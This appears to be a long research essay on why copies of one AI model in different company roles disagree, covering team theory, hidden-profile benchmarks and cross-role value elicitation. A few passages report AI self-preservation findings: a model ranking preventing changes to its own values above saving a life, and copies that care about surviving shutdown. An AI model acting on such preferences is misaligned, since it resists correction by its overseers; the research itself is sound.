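Sharing everything takes time and computing power, so even copies with a single goal may do better if some information stays with one copy. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of this in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. They defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). In a dictionary entry on the theory, Radner (2018) adds that members also share beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

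*Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) defines the model formally. Each member *i* receives a signal *sᵢ* and takes an action *aᵢ*. The team chooses a rule that turns signals into actions, and the best rule maximizes the expected value of one shared payoff, *u*(*a*, *θ*), where *a* is all the members' actions and *θ* is the true state of the world. Much of the theory is about how members should communicate when communication is costly.

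Suppose both copies value a good shipment at *G* and a bad one at −4*G*. At *p* = 0.1, the sales copy expects to gain 0.5*G* by shipping. If it also read the safety desk's file, it would put the risk at 8/35 and expect to lose *G*/7 by shipping, so reading the file saves *G*/7 on this batch. On most other batches, the file might change nothing. If having the sales copy read every complaint costs more than it saves overall, the best rule is for the sales copy to rely on its own summary. It will then sometimes press to ship a batch that the safety copy wants to hold, even though both copies are doing what their shared goal requires.

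*Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) notes that members of real organizations usually differ in their goals as well as in their actions and information, and that Marschak and Radner's team theory left out the differences in goals. More information is always better when everyone has the same goal, but it can make things worse when goals differ. A copy that hides a file from a colleague, when sharing it would take no effort or resources, is therefore acting as if their goals differ, which suggests that the copies are not a team.

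### How different values keep information from spreading

Copies with different values may not tell each other what they know, so their beliefs can stay different too. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They found that the sender is deliberately vague, in effect reporting only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

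A simplified version of the shipping decision shows why. Suppose the sales copy decides whether to ship, but only the safety copy knows the risk, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The safety copy can tell the sales copy anything.

If both copies have a threshold of 0.2, the safety copy warns exactly when the risk is above 0.2. The average risk when it warns is then 0.3, so the sales copy holds the batch, and both are satisfied. If the safety copy's threshold is 0.1 instead, the average risk when it warns falls to 0.25. That is still above 0.2, so the sales copy obeys, although it holds some batches it would have preferred to ship.

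If the sales copy's threshold rises to 0.33, an average of 0.25 is no longer enough to stop it, so it ignores every warning. It ships even when the risk is 0.38 and both copies would want to hold, because the safety copy would have given the same warning at 0.15. If an observer then asked for their estimates, the safety copy would say 0.38 and the sales copy about 0.2, and the observer would probably conclude that the copies only needed to talk more.

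This breakdown depends on messages that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. A company that runs copies can send every original file to both desks automatically. Then the copies can neither lie about the evidence nor withhold it, whatever their values are.

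### What should remain after pooling

If the copies honestly share all their information, their estimates should converge, but any difference between their thresholds should remain. Here is how the shipping dispute could end in four situations.

| Situation | Thresholds (sales, safety) | Estimates after discussion (sales, safety) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read both files | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.23 | Both hold |
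| Both read both files, but their values differ | 0.33, 0.10 | 0.23, 0.23 | Sales ships, safety holds |
| Both read both files, but the sales role lowers its prior to 0.1 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.23 | Sales ships, safety holds |
| Safety reads both files, sales reads only its own | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.23 | Sales ships, safety holds |

The copies still disagree in the last three rows, but their values differ in only one of them. Their probability estimates distinguish that row from the other two. If the copies sincerely give the same probability and still make opposite decisions on every rerun, different values are the natural explanation. If their probabilities still differ, either something went wrong when they pooled their information or they are reading the evidence differently.

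### People who kept disagreeing with a shared goal

Psychologists have studied people in a similar position. In 1965 Kenneth Hammond proposed a way to create disagreement in the laboratory between people who want the same thing. *Compromise, Learning and Cognitive Change as a Function of Induced Cognitive Conflict* (Wharton, 1966) describes the method. Two people are first trained to think differently about a problem, usually by relying on different cues. They then work together on similar problems. In one version, people judged how democratic a country's institutions were from two cues, the freedom of its elections and the state's control over individuals. Someone trained to rely on elections will often disagree with someone trained to rely on state control, even though both only want the right answer.

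On each problem, the two people make private judgments, discuss them and agree on a joint answer. Each then makes a second private judgment, which shows whether they have changed their mind or just gone along with the other. The same check would work for copies. After a discussion, an experimenter could fork each copy and ask the fork for its own estimate.

Hammond, Berndt Brehmer and their colleagues found that disagreement often persisted even when people were motivated to agree. The reason was unexpected. The two people's policies, meaning the ways they weighed the cues, did become more alike. But people gave up their old policies faster than they learned new ones, so they became less consistent, and their actual judgments stayed almost as far apart as before. Researchers in this tradition describe agreement with the approximation

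*r* ≈ *G* × *R*₁ × *R*₂,

where *r* is the correlation between the two people's judgments. *G* here is the similarity of their policies (not the gain from shipping), and *R*₁ and *R*₂ measure how consistently each person applies their own policy. For example, if the policies are fairly similar (*G* = 0.7) and both people are very consistent (0.95 each), *r* is about 0.63. If the policies become identical but consistency falls to 0.8 each, *r* is 0.64. They now agree completely in principle and disagree just as much in practice.

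These experiments are good evidence against treating persistent disagreement as a sign of different values, because the participants had no conflict of interest. They don't contradict Aumann. Both people could see the problem, but they had learned their policies from different training examples and had no way to share them. Unmodified copies can do better, since one can read the other's entire context, including its notes. Fine-tuned copies are more like Hammond's participants, because part of what they have learned is in their weights. The counterpart of inconsistency in copies is sampling noise, which an experimenter can measure with reruns.

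Hammond and Brehmer also developed a computer program, POLICY, that let the parties compare how they were weighing the cues. Such feedback can help people resolve a conflict faster. For the shipping dispute, this suggests asking each copy what it concluded and how much weight it gave to the factory summary and to the letter.

Stubbornness isn't a reliable sign of different values either. In *Position change in cognitive conflict as a function of the cue-criterion relationship*, Druckman ran a simulation in which some differences in how the parties weighted cues polarized them ideologically, and those parties resisted yielding. A disagreement about which evidence to trust can look like a disagreement about principles, and among people it can become one.

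Continued disagreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence of different values unless the copies shared all their information, and groups of language models often fail to bring up facts that only one member has. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its two copies have different values. Suppose also that after an ordinary discussion, copies with different values still disagree 90 percent of the time, and copies with the same values still disagree 60 percent of the time. Continued disagreement should then raise the manufacturer's estimate from 10 percent to only about 14 percent. If sharing all their information cut the rate of disagreement between copies with the same values to 10 percent, continued disagreement would raise the estimate to 50 percent.

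## Experiments that give copies different information

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a way to test whether a group can combine what its members know. In their design, called a hidden profile, all the members know shared facts that point to a wrong answer, and each also has private facts that point to a different one. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts. Human groups often fail because they spend most of the discussion on what everyone already knows.

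*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of AI agents that use this design. The agents in a group are normally copies of one model. They start with different facts in their contexts, and nobody tells them that their facts differ. In one task, four agents play village leaders who must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain.

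| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four | West City is across a bridge, and its hotels are ready with supplies. |
| All four | East Town is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. |
| All four | North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, but a mudslide blocks the trails. Its school is usable but lacks privacy. |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
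| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. |

North Hill looks like the worst choice based on the shared facts. But agents 1 and 2 can work out together that the bridge is about to flood, and agents 3 and 4 can work out together that fire has cut off the tunnel. That leaves only the driveway to North Hill. No private fact is enough by itself. Agent 4, for example, knows there is a fire but not where it is.

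Li and colleagues first tried three tasks of this kind on people and on GPT-4.1. The people worked in groups of four, chatted for 15 minutes, and earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group got it right.

| | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

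The researchers adapted five more tasks from studies of human groups and had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks. They kept the 57 candidates that groups of GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80 percent of the time when every agent had all the facts, and at most 20 percent of the time when each agent had only its own share. Because these tasks were chosen to be hard for groups whose members have different facts, the benchmark's failure rates don't show how often ordinary work would go wrong.

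Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussion. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. The generated tasks offer at least three options, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time at most. The groups did no better than that because the facts that all members shared led them toward a particular wrong answer.

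### Why the full-information control works

The controls are single agents that have all the facts and the same weights, options and goal as the agents in the groups. If the groups had failed because their agents were pursuing something other than the right answer, giving an agent the missing facts wouldn't have helped. It helped a great deal, so most of the failure must come from the information the agents had when they chose.

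The agents in the control also skip the discussion, so the control cannot rule out that discussion itself lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on 18 of the tasks by making every agent post everything it knew in its first message before the groups discussed the problem as usual. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This kind of control would miss a modest difference in values. Once everyone knows the bridge is about to flood and fire has cut off the tunnel, a leader who cares about comfort and one who cares only about safety will both choose North Hill. A sales copy and a safety copy could pass the same test and still disagree about a batch with a moderate risk of defects.

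Li and colleagues also gave every agent the same goal, so the agents' values had little chance to diverge. Any experiment that assigns a common goal can show that different information is enough to make copies disagree, but it can't measure how often copies in different roles have different values.

### Agreement can hide different beliefs

HiddenBench measures wrong answers, not disagreement among agents. Many groups quickly agreed on the wrong place, and their unanimous votes hid that the agents still had different evidence.

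Groups can also answer correctly while getting the underlying facts wrong. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups medical and disaster-response cases in which one agent had misleading evidence and the shared notes contained false facts. They tested GPT, Gemini and Qwen models in 21 combinations of model and setting. On average, the groups answered correctly 64.7 percent of the time, but they scored 43.1 percent on reconstructing the true facts and identified the misleading source only 14.3 percent of the time. These errors matter when later questions depend on those facts. When models wrote broader clinical plans from notes that still contained errors, 43 percent of the plans conflicted with plans based on the correct facts.

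At the manufacturer, a false belief about one supplier could go unnoticed until that supplier's parts arrive, and the resulting disagreement might look like a sudden change of priorities.

### Where the information gets lost

Li and colleagues tried several changes to find out why the groups failed, mostly with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Accuracy rose from 10.8 percent after five rounds of discussion to 23.3 percent after 15, then fell to 13.3 percent after 20. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Larger groups gained less from discussion. It added 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and 0.6 in groups of seven, although there were only five tasks for groups of seven.

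Li and colleagues conclude that agents can use facts once they have them but fail to look for facts that others might have. Models that did well reacted to new information ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for more. Weaker models settled on the obvious choice before anyone had mentioned the dam.

The format is probably partly to blame too, because the prompt told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that message length can matter a lot. Its team problems came from real contracts, company filings, medical texts and software. On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit on GPT-5.5's messages from 32 to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) increased success from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. A limit of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

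*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided a data set among 2 to 100 copies of one model, and every copy had to report an answer for the whole set, such as its largest number or a sorted list. The benchmark's 30 tasks were run with six group sizes, three ways of communicating and three open models, for 1,620 experiments. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 36.9 percent. A single copy could often do the task when it had all the data. On the hardest type of task at the smallest size, one copy of GPT-OSS-120B with all the data solved 80 percent, while two copies that each had half the data solved 41 percent.

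Liu and colleagues argue that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. In 28.6 percent of the runs they classified, an agent received all the data and still computed the wrong answer, which fits their conclusion. But in 37.2 percent of runs, agents submitted an answer too early, which is closer to the failure in HiddenBench. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In another run, 100 agents computed a checksum, a single number derived from all the data. Eighty-six settled on 146, and the other 14 gave 11 different answers. Differences in what the agents value are very unlikely to explain that spread, because no agent has a stake in a checksum.

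The two benchmarks involve different tasks, which may explain why their designers attribute failures to different causes. A dozen facts about an evacuation are easy to reason about once an agent has them all, whereas a list split among 100 agents still requires an exact calculation after they have shared their parts.

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested these possible causes separately. In one task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. When the agents passed on the specifications, a final reader judged all 60 cases correctly. When they exchanged only their probabilities that the product matched the order, the best way of combining those probabilities got 44 right. The two Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the loss came entirely from what they sent. This is a practical limit on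 the agreement theorems, since honest and accurate opinions can leave out evidence needed to judge the case.

Sending all the information wasn't always enough either. When Chu and Shen gave a reader a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. When allowed to reason more, it got all 25 right.

### How far better procedures help

A short discussion procedure recovers much of the accuracy that agents lose in HiddenBench. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The procedure doesn't involve telling the agents that their information differs. On 18 tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 80 percent and that of two Gemini models from 17.3 and 4.3 percent to more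 than 70 percent.

Appointing a dissenter is less reliable. When Li and colleagues told one agent to object, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three evacuation-style tasks roughly doubled, from 23.3 to 49.2 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no dissenters, and adding one cut its accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. A company therefore can't assume that a safety copy told to object will bring out facts the other copies missed.

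Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, added a controller that manages the discussion but doesn't answer the question. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each option. The controller looks for problems such as repetition, disagreement or high confidence without new evidence, then chooses to challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence or bring in a quiet agent. It calls on the agent whose view is furthest from the group's for a challenge or clarification, and on the agent that has spoken least for new evidence.

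Across 12 models, average accuracy on HiddenBench tasks rose from 26 percent in ordinary discussion to 83 percent with a controller that followed fixed rules. The scores with the controller appear to come from 45 of the 65 tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in tasks can't explain most of the gain. Even if ordinary groups had failed all 20 of the other tasks, they would have scored less than 40 percent on these 45. Removing the controller's option to bring in quiet agents lowered accuracy the most, which fits the view that the main problem is getting private facts into the discussion.

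Consilience also has a statistical guarantee, but it covers only the choice of the next move in the discussion, judged by the controller's own score, and not whether the answer is correct. Checking a move against the alternatives requires trying each one in a separate copy of the conversation, which takes a lot of computation.

More communication can also make useful facts harder to find. In one TeamGym experiment on tax problems, some agents had none of the relevant facts. When Park and colleagues gave those agents background documents to read, the team's success rate fell from 69.7 to 22.5 percent. Deleting those agents' messages before the final decision restored it to 68.9 percent. Two desks can easily share every file automatically, but a company with hundreds of copies would need to filter what they send one another.

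### Whether newer models do better

Newer models do better on only some tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 67.1 percent, but the GPT-5 models did no better than the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini. In Babu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4-Pro solved 95.4 percent of the tasks when it had all the facts but only 43.1 percent in ordinary discussion.

TeamGym reports more encouraging results. Splitting the decisive facts among agents lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points across eight models, but several of those models were small or old. The success rate of GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fell only slightly on most legal and financial problems but much more on medical records and software.

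| GPT-5.5's task | One copy with all decisive facts | Team with split facts |
|---|---|---|
| Merger agreements | 100% | 100% |
| Tax calculations | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Claims about company filings | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Medical records | 96.6% | 65.5% |
| Questions about software | 84.4% | 43.8% |
| Software repair | 72.2% | 19.4% |

Each row covers between 12 and 45 problems, so small differences mean little. These teams also had an easier job than the groups in HiddenBench, because a coordinator questioned the agents one at a time and the problems weren't designed to make the shared facts misleading.

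When agents had to find their facts in longer documents, success fell by another 19.9 points on average. GPT-5.5's score on the tax problems dropped from 91.1 to 22.2 percent. But a single copy that read all the documents reached only 40 percent, so much of that drop comes from the difficulty of finding the facts rather than the difficulty of working together.

### Groups that split into camps

*Flag Game* (2026), a game developed at NTT Research, measures lasting disagreement directly. Each agent sees a different piece of a hidden flag, and the group must name the country. Some pieces are distinctive, while others could belong to many flags. The agents make a first guess and then communicate.

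*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's summary of the results for the lab, reports that among groups of 4 to 128 agents, accuracy peaked at 16. In one case, a group of 16 agreed on the right country, while a group of 64 split between two answers. The researchers call a group polarized if it has no strong consensus and at least two answers each keep 25 percent or more of the agents. Adding agents can increase support for both the right answer and a plausible rival, and agents in each camp then reinforce one another.

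The agents in the game had the same task, and their different views of the flag were enough to start the split. An outsider could still easily mistake the two stable camps for a conflict of principles. The details depend on the models and how they communicate, so 16 is not a general limit.

### Measuring a belief separately from a threshold

Smolin and Wilder estimate how strongly an agent's belief affects its choice, which none of these benchmarks does. They give the agent 16 prompts per case. In three, the agent states how likely the event is, as a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In another, it makes a plain decision. The other 12 cover four levels of stakes, each worded in three equivalent ways (as a threshold, as penalties for mistakes or as a bet).

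Smolin and Wilder first used some of the cases to learn how answers to each prompt depend on the hidden belief *z*. For a new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a wording or subject they had left out of the fitting.

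In the decision equation, the threshold is the probability whose logit is −α/β. If α = 4.4 and β = 2, the logit is −2.2 and the threshold is about 10 percent.

Decisions alone can't determine this number, because a copy that is pessimistic about every case can make the same decisions as one with a lower threshold. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by assuming that the model's stated probabilities equal *z* on average.

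The estimated threshold is therefore only as trustworthy as the stated probabilities. A safety copy that always exaggerates the risk in its reports will seem to have a higher threshold than it does.

Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version with two hidden numbers per case, to check whether some disposition besides belief was affecting the answers, but its predictions were no better. This suggests that one belief, with a fixed threshold for each prompt, describes these models well in one setting. Smolin and Wilder didn't compare copies in different organizational roles, so the result doesn't show whether a sales role and a safety role would produce the same threshold.

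### Different beliefs from identical evidence

Smolin and Wilder found in a branching test that a copy's line of reasoning accounts for about half the variation in its stated probabilities. They took 30 cases in each of three settings and had each model write five separate lines of reasoning about each case. They then asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and setting.

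These differences carried over into decisions. In a second version of the experiment, with 20 lines of reasoning per case, Smolin and Wilder predicted copies' decisions from stated probabilities, and vice versa. The predictions were generally better when the probabilities and decisions came from the same line of reasoning than when they came from different ones.

The branching test covered only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither of which is among the strongest models in the study. "Half the variation" is a proportion, so the full spread of answers could be wide or very narrow. A company would have to measure the noise floor for its own model and kind of decision.

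To do that, it should restart copies from the original context, before they have reasoned about the case. Suppose a share ρ of the variance comes from the line of reasoning. If the company samples *m* lines of reasoning and asks for *n* answers after each, the variance of the average answer is

σ² × [ρ/*m* + (1 − ρ)/(*mn*)],

where σ² is the variance of a single answer. With ρ = 0.5, asking 25 times after one line of reasoning leaves 52 percent of the original variance. Asking once after each of 25 lines of reasoning leaves only 4 percent. Forking a copy just before it answers is still the right way to learn what that particular copy believes, but it makes the noise floor look too low.

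HiddenBench's accuracy figures don't establish a noise floor, meaning how often agents disagree when they have the same information. Agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. Two of them would never disagree if they always gave the same wrong answers on the same tasks, but would disagree about a third of the time if their errors fell at random across tasks.

For a yes-or-no decision, suppose the sales copy ships a batch in a share *s* of its reruns and the safety copy ships it in a share *t*. Two reruns of the sales copy disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), and two reruns of the safety copy disagree with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*). The noise floor is the average of these two probabilities. A rerun of the sales copy and a rerun of the safety copy disagree with probability *s*(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *s*), which exceeds the noise floor by (*s* − *t*)².

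Suppose the sales copy ships in 70 percent of reruns and the safety copy in 50 percent. The two copies then disagree half the time, but two reruns of the same copy disagree 46 percent of the time on average (the noise floor), so the difference between the copies adds only four points. Detecting such a difference takes many reruns. With ten reruns per copy, the standard error of the gap between their shipping rates is about 21 points, larger than the true gap of 20. With 100 reruns per copy, it is about 7 points.

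## Asking the same value questions across roles

A company can test whether the sales copy and the safety copy rank outcomes differently by asking both the same value questions, with the facts stipulated, and comparing their answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed most of this method, called cross-role value elicitation, in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They studied each model's default character, so comparing roles extends their method.

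### The procedure

For the shipping dispute, it would go like this:

1. Fork each copy during ordinary work, so that its role instructions, notes and messages stay in its context. A new copy with nothing but a job title would lack any history that might have changed its priorities.
2. List outcomes that matter to both desks, such as "an order arrives a week late" and "a customer suffers a minor burn", plus "nothing changes". Put the relevant facts in each description, and tell the copy to treat them as true and complete.
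3. Show a fork two outcomes and require it to choose one. Use a new fork for every question. Ask about each pair many times, in both orders and in several wordings.
4. Fit a utility scale to each role's choices.
5. Repeat the exercise with new forks of the same two copies. The gap between two scales from the same role is the noise floor.
6. Check whether the gap between the roles is larger than that floor.

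Asking each question with the options in both orders matters because a copy may favor an option for its place in the list. If it always picks the first option, each outcome wins half the time, and the copy looks indifferent in the fit. A third role with no stake in shipping, such as booking meeting rooms, is a useful control because any role prompt might shift the answers a little.

Comparing every pair of 50 outcomes takes 24,500 answers per role, because there are 1,225 pairs and each is asked ten times in each order. Mazeika and colleagues need fewer questions because they start with a random set of pairs and fit a rough scale to the answers. They then ask mainly about outcomes that are close together on that scale and have appeared in few comparisons so far.

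The company should choose questions on which the model's training leaves room for disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, wrote over 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values, and scored the answers of twelve models from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The models disagreed sharply on over 70,000 of the requests. On requests with high disagreement, all five OpenAI models broke OpenAI's published rules 5 to 13 times as often as usual, frequently because the rules conflicted or were ambiguous. These models differ in their weights, so the study doesn't show that roles can divide copies of one model. It does suggest that copies are more likely to disagree about a trade-off between late orders and minor burns than about mass murder.

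### From choices to a utility scale

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. The curve for outcome *x* has mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The model chooses whichever outcome gets the higher draw, so

Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is ½, the copy picks the better outcome Φ(1) = 84 percent of the time. Fitting the scale means finding the means and variances that best explain the recorded choices.

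The fitted scale should also predict choices that the company left out of the fit. If it can't, a single ranking may not describe the copy. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for using several rankings. Two roles could then share the same rankings but weight them differently.

A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so the company can't directly compare the sales copy's number for a burn with the safety copy's. It can set "nothing changes" to zero for both and compare their ratios of loss to gain. If a copy puts a sound delivery at 0.5 and a burn at −1, its ratio is 2. If it puts the burn at −4.5 instead, the ratio is 9.

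These ratios need a check, because the method infers the distance between two outcomes from how consistently the copy chooses between them. A copy that avoids a burn every time might mind it moderately or enormously. The company can find out which by offering the copy gambles and raising the stated chance of a burn until it switches to "nothing changes". The shipping threshold assumes that a copy values a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to doing this.

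### An invented example

Suppose the company skips the second step and asks both copies to choose between "the batch ships today" and "the batch waits". Both value a sound shipment at 1, waiting at 0 and a defective shipment at −4. But each has read only its own file, so the sales copy puts the risk of a defect at 0.1 and the safety copy at 0.4. Shipping is then worth

- 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 to the sales copy;
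- 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 to the safety copy.

When each variance is ½, the sales copy chooses to ship 69 percent of the time and the safety copy 16 percent. Shipping's positions on the two copies' fitted scales differ by 1.5 units, which looks like a large difference in values.

The company then adds to the question that an independent test has established a 25 percent chance of a defect. Shipping is now worth 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 to both copies, and the gap disappears. The gap would have remained if their ratios of loss to gain had really been 2 and 9.

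| | Sales copy ships | Safety copy ships |
|---|---|---|
| Same values, risk left open | 69% | 16% |
| Same values, risk stipulated at 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Different values, risk stipulated at 25% | 60% | 7% |

With 100 answers per role, rates of 43 and 37 percent would be no sign of a difference.

### How much a role or task changes the answers

A prompt can change a model's expressed preferences almost completely. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to do, and fitted a separate utility scale for each character the model was prompted to play. The correlation between an evil character's utilities and the default Assistant's was −0.15, so the two rankings were nearly unrelated. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity, the preference vector, that tracks the models' choices between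 tasks.

Companies are more likely to give a model a job title than to tell it to be evil, and a job title has milder effects. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models moods, occupations, personalities or political positions. They then scored the models' consistency in surveys, essays, posts and chats over five runs, where 0 is perfectly consistent and 1 is random. When Llama 3.3 70B had an occupation, it scored 0.23 on expressing that occupation, 0.16 on personality and 0.74 on politics. With a job title, the model thus also showed a fairly consistent personality that nobody had assigned. The politics score is high partly because neutral answers count as inconsistent, and many of the tasks gave the model little reason to express a political view.

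The study closest to a cross-role comparison varies the task instead of the role. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same questions either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

One set of questions compared countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the sampling randomness did so in 8 of 150 (5%), which is about what chance alone would produce.

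The other set compared 50 outcomes involving human lives, animals, money, world events, more power for AI and the model's own survival. The overall rankings barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, and the average shift between two tasks was a factor of 1.55.

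A shift by a factor of 1.55 would matter at the factory. If a copy's ratio of loss to gain rose from 4 to 6.2, it would stop shipping at a 14 percent risk instead of 20 percent. But noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest, so the company would have to compare the 2.47 with the same figure from five repeats of a single task.

The preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, varied most with the task. In a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples contained cycles (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*).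 Both results can hold because a model's preferences can be coherent within each context and still differ between contexts.

### What a long history does

An organization's copies also accumulate context as they work. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions inside long logs of software work and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed, but these logs were unrelated to the questions.

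History related to the question has a larger effect. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after a task. Some models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds, or faced a model that tried to persuade them. Others read political texts or researched them online. Geng and colleagues also had the models choose between tools whose use implied a view, such as plastic or reusable utensils.

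| Activity | GPT-5: stated view changed | GPT-5: action changed | Claude 4 Sonnet: stated view changed | Claude 4 Sonnet: action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Online research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated views after reading, the most of any model tested. The debate and persuasion figures probably overstate how much models would change their views on typical questions, because Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which two models had already given opposite answers. They call everything they measured a belief, but their measure doesn't separate a model that changes its stance on a moral dilemma because of new facts from one that does so because it ranks the outcomes differently.

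For the manufacturer, months of arguing with the safety desk could therefore change the sales copy's answers more than its job title does, which is the reason to fork working copies instead of starting new ones.

### What a copy takes itself to be

Experiments on AI identity have found that changing what an AI thinks it is can change its behavior as much as changing its goals. It might think it is the current conversation, a character that appears in many conversations, or the weights. Suppose the company plans to end the sales copy's conversation and start another from the same weights. A copy that cares about its own survival would see this as its end if it thinks it is the conversation, but not if it thinks it is the weights.

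In the shared value *v*(*w*, *i*), the change affects *i*, the position from which the copy ranks outcomes, but not *v*. A role prompt can easily make this change by accident. "You are the sales desk" invites the copy to identify with the desk, while "you are helping the sales desk" doesn't. Questions that contain the word "you" are therefore ambiguous, including many in the list of 500 outcomes. The company can replace "you are shut down" with "this conversation ends and the weights remain in use", and ask the question again with each kind of identity stated. If the gap between the roles closes when both copies have the same stated identity, it came from what the copies took themselves to be.

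### Threats to validity and partial remedies

The sales copy may be giving the answer it thinks a salesperson would give or that its employer wants from a sales desk. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a change in either the model's preferences or what it thinks the user expects. The company can ask one fork what the sales desk should prefer, ask another what would be best for the company, and tell a third that the role's instructions don't apply to this answer. If only the first gives a sales-like ranking, the copy is probably treating its objective as information about its job. This is only a partial remedy because a copy told to ignore one role may start playing another, such as the fair-minded employee.

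Unstable answers can also look like disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) again found a hierarchy of countries when it compared lives on a scale with four answers, but when it added a fifth, neutral answer, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. Indifference may be common. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about stated preferences, they did so 48 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

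The layout of the answers can also affect the results. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on opinion texts changed models' agreement with statements. Listing the possible answers in reverse order usually reversed the direction of the measured change. A company should therefore include a neutral answer in some of its questions, and trust a gap between roles only if it exceeds the noise floor and has the same direction in every format. Neutral answers still need interpretation, because a model that answers "depends" may be evading the question or may be right that the question left something out.

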